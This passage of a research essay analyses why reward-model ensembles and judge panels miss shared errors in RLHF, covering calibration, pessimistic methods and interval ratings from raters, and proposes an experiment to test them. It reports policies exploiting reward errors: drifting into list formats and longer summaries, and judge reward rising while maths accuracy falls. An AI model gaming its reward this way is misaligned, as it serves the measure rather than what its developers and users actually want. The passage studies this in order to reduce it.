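Ensembles of reward models miss errors that all their members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length. The reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their agreement did not indicate accuracy. Similarly, in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward from a group of judges kept rising late in training while accuracy on maths problems fell.

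Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores can reveal a shared error. If every judge gives an answer 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and every judge may be 3 points too high. The scores are identical in both cases. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, then $J$ judges are worth only

$$J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The researchers' panels of four were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. In another test, five judges selected from 32 answers to each maths problem. The plain average found a correct answer for 10% of the problems, and none of five other rules reliably did better.

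Poor calibration makes the variance penalty the wrong size. If a reward model's predicted standard deviation is half the true value, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be, and the effective reward in the earlier example is 5.75 instead of 5. Hahami and colleagues add that ordinary comparison labels discard the information needed for calibration, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference produce the same label.

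Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, train AI judges to predict the share of people who prefer an answer. The judge's reward for predicting $p$ is $1-(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the sampled person prefers the answer and 0 otherwise. The average reward is highest when the prediction matches the true share. If 70% of people prefer the answer, predicting 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, while predicting 100% gives 0.70. For one model, training reduced the squared error to 0.076, compared with 0.107 for a prompted judge that reasoned first. Simply rescaling an untrained judge's probabilities gave an error of 0.084 and slightly better calibration. The preferences came from a language model playing random personas, not from people.

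*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates its intervals with conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set their width, and gives uncertain rewards less weight in training. Its method identified reliable predictions better than other methods on three datasets, but it still needs broader testing in policy training. Calibration on held-out answers may also fail once the policy starts producing different ones.

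The opposite failure is excess caution, as the worst-case method's gold reward of 0.79 shows. Pessimism can also overlook good but unusual answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the answer with the highest lower confidence bound. Its guarantee requires the data to cover the best answers, though not all possible ones. If the best answer is unlike anything raters saw, its lower bound will be low and the method will probably not select it.

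### What interval ratings could repair

Interval ratings could fix errors that reward models share because raters guessed. If a hundred raters report "4 to 8" instead of 6, the data include their uncertainty, and every reward model fitted to both ends of the interval can learn it. Interval ratings would not directly fix the list-format error, because the reward models were extrapolating to answers that no rater had seen. To fix that error, the developer would have to collect new ratings as the policy changes.

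Such ratings could also provide the outside evidence that a panel of judges lacks. If all the judges score an answer 8 and a careful rater gives it "4 to 6", the judges share an error of at least 2 points, provided the rater's range contains the correct score. But an error in the range would look the same as an error shared by the judges. Afrin and Shihab show how to separate the two with a second source of evidence whose errors are unrelated to the rater's, such as a program that checks the answer. They had 80 pairs of answers for their own guarantee and estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000.

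Developers could also calibrate the reward model's uncertainty directly against the widths of the ranges that raters report. But people tend to understate their uncertainty, so developers would still have to check some ranges against scores established later.

Ranges could reduce excess caution because they show which answers need it. Instead of one budget $\delta$ for the whole prompt, the regret method could use a lower end $l_i$ and an upper end $u_i$ for each answer. If the scores vary independently, regret relative to answer $i$ is largest when that answer is at its upper end and all others are at their lower ends. The largest regret is therefore

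$$\max_i\big(u_i-(u_i-l_i)\pi_i\big)-\sum_j\pi_j l_j$$

Training would reward every answer at the lower end of its interval, except the answer with the largest value in the first term, which would be rewarded at the upper end. For the headphones, the rewards balance at the same mixture as before, where the assistant recommends returning them to the shop 75% of the time and buying a cable otherwise.

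An experiment could test these possibilities by mixing complete prompts with prompts that omit a fact the researchers know. One group of raters would give single scores and another would give ranges, with the same total rating time for each group. The researchers would then train separate policies on the single scores, the single scores with an ensemble penalty, and the ranges. They would train a fourth policy on the ranges with their midpoints unchanged but their widths shuffled between answers. This would keep the training about as cautious overall, but the caution would no longer match the raters' doubts.

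People who know the missing facts should judge the results, comparing policies that have drifted equally far from the reference policy. About 780 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true win rate of 55% from 50%. Each method would also need many training runs. Afrin and Shihab's pilot study of policy training used three per method, which was too few to show whether there was a benefit.

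If the ranges help only on prompts with missing facts, and shuffling their widths removes the benefit, then the raters' reported doubts are useful. If the shuffled version does equally well, the benefit comes from general caution, which an ensemble can provide more easily. If a policy trained on ranges still drifts into writing lists, that would confirm that ranges alone do not prevent extrapolation errors.
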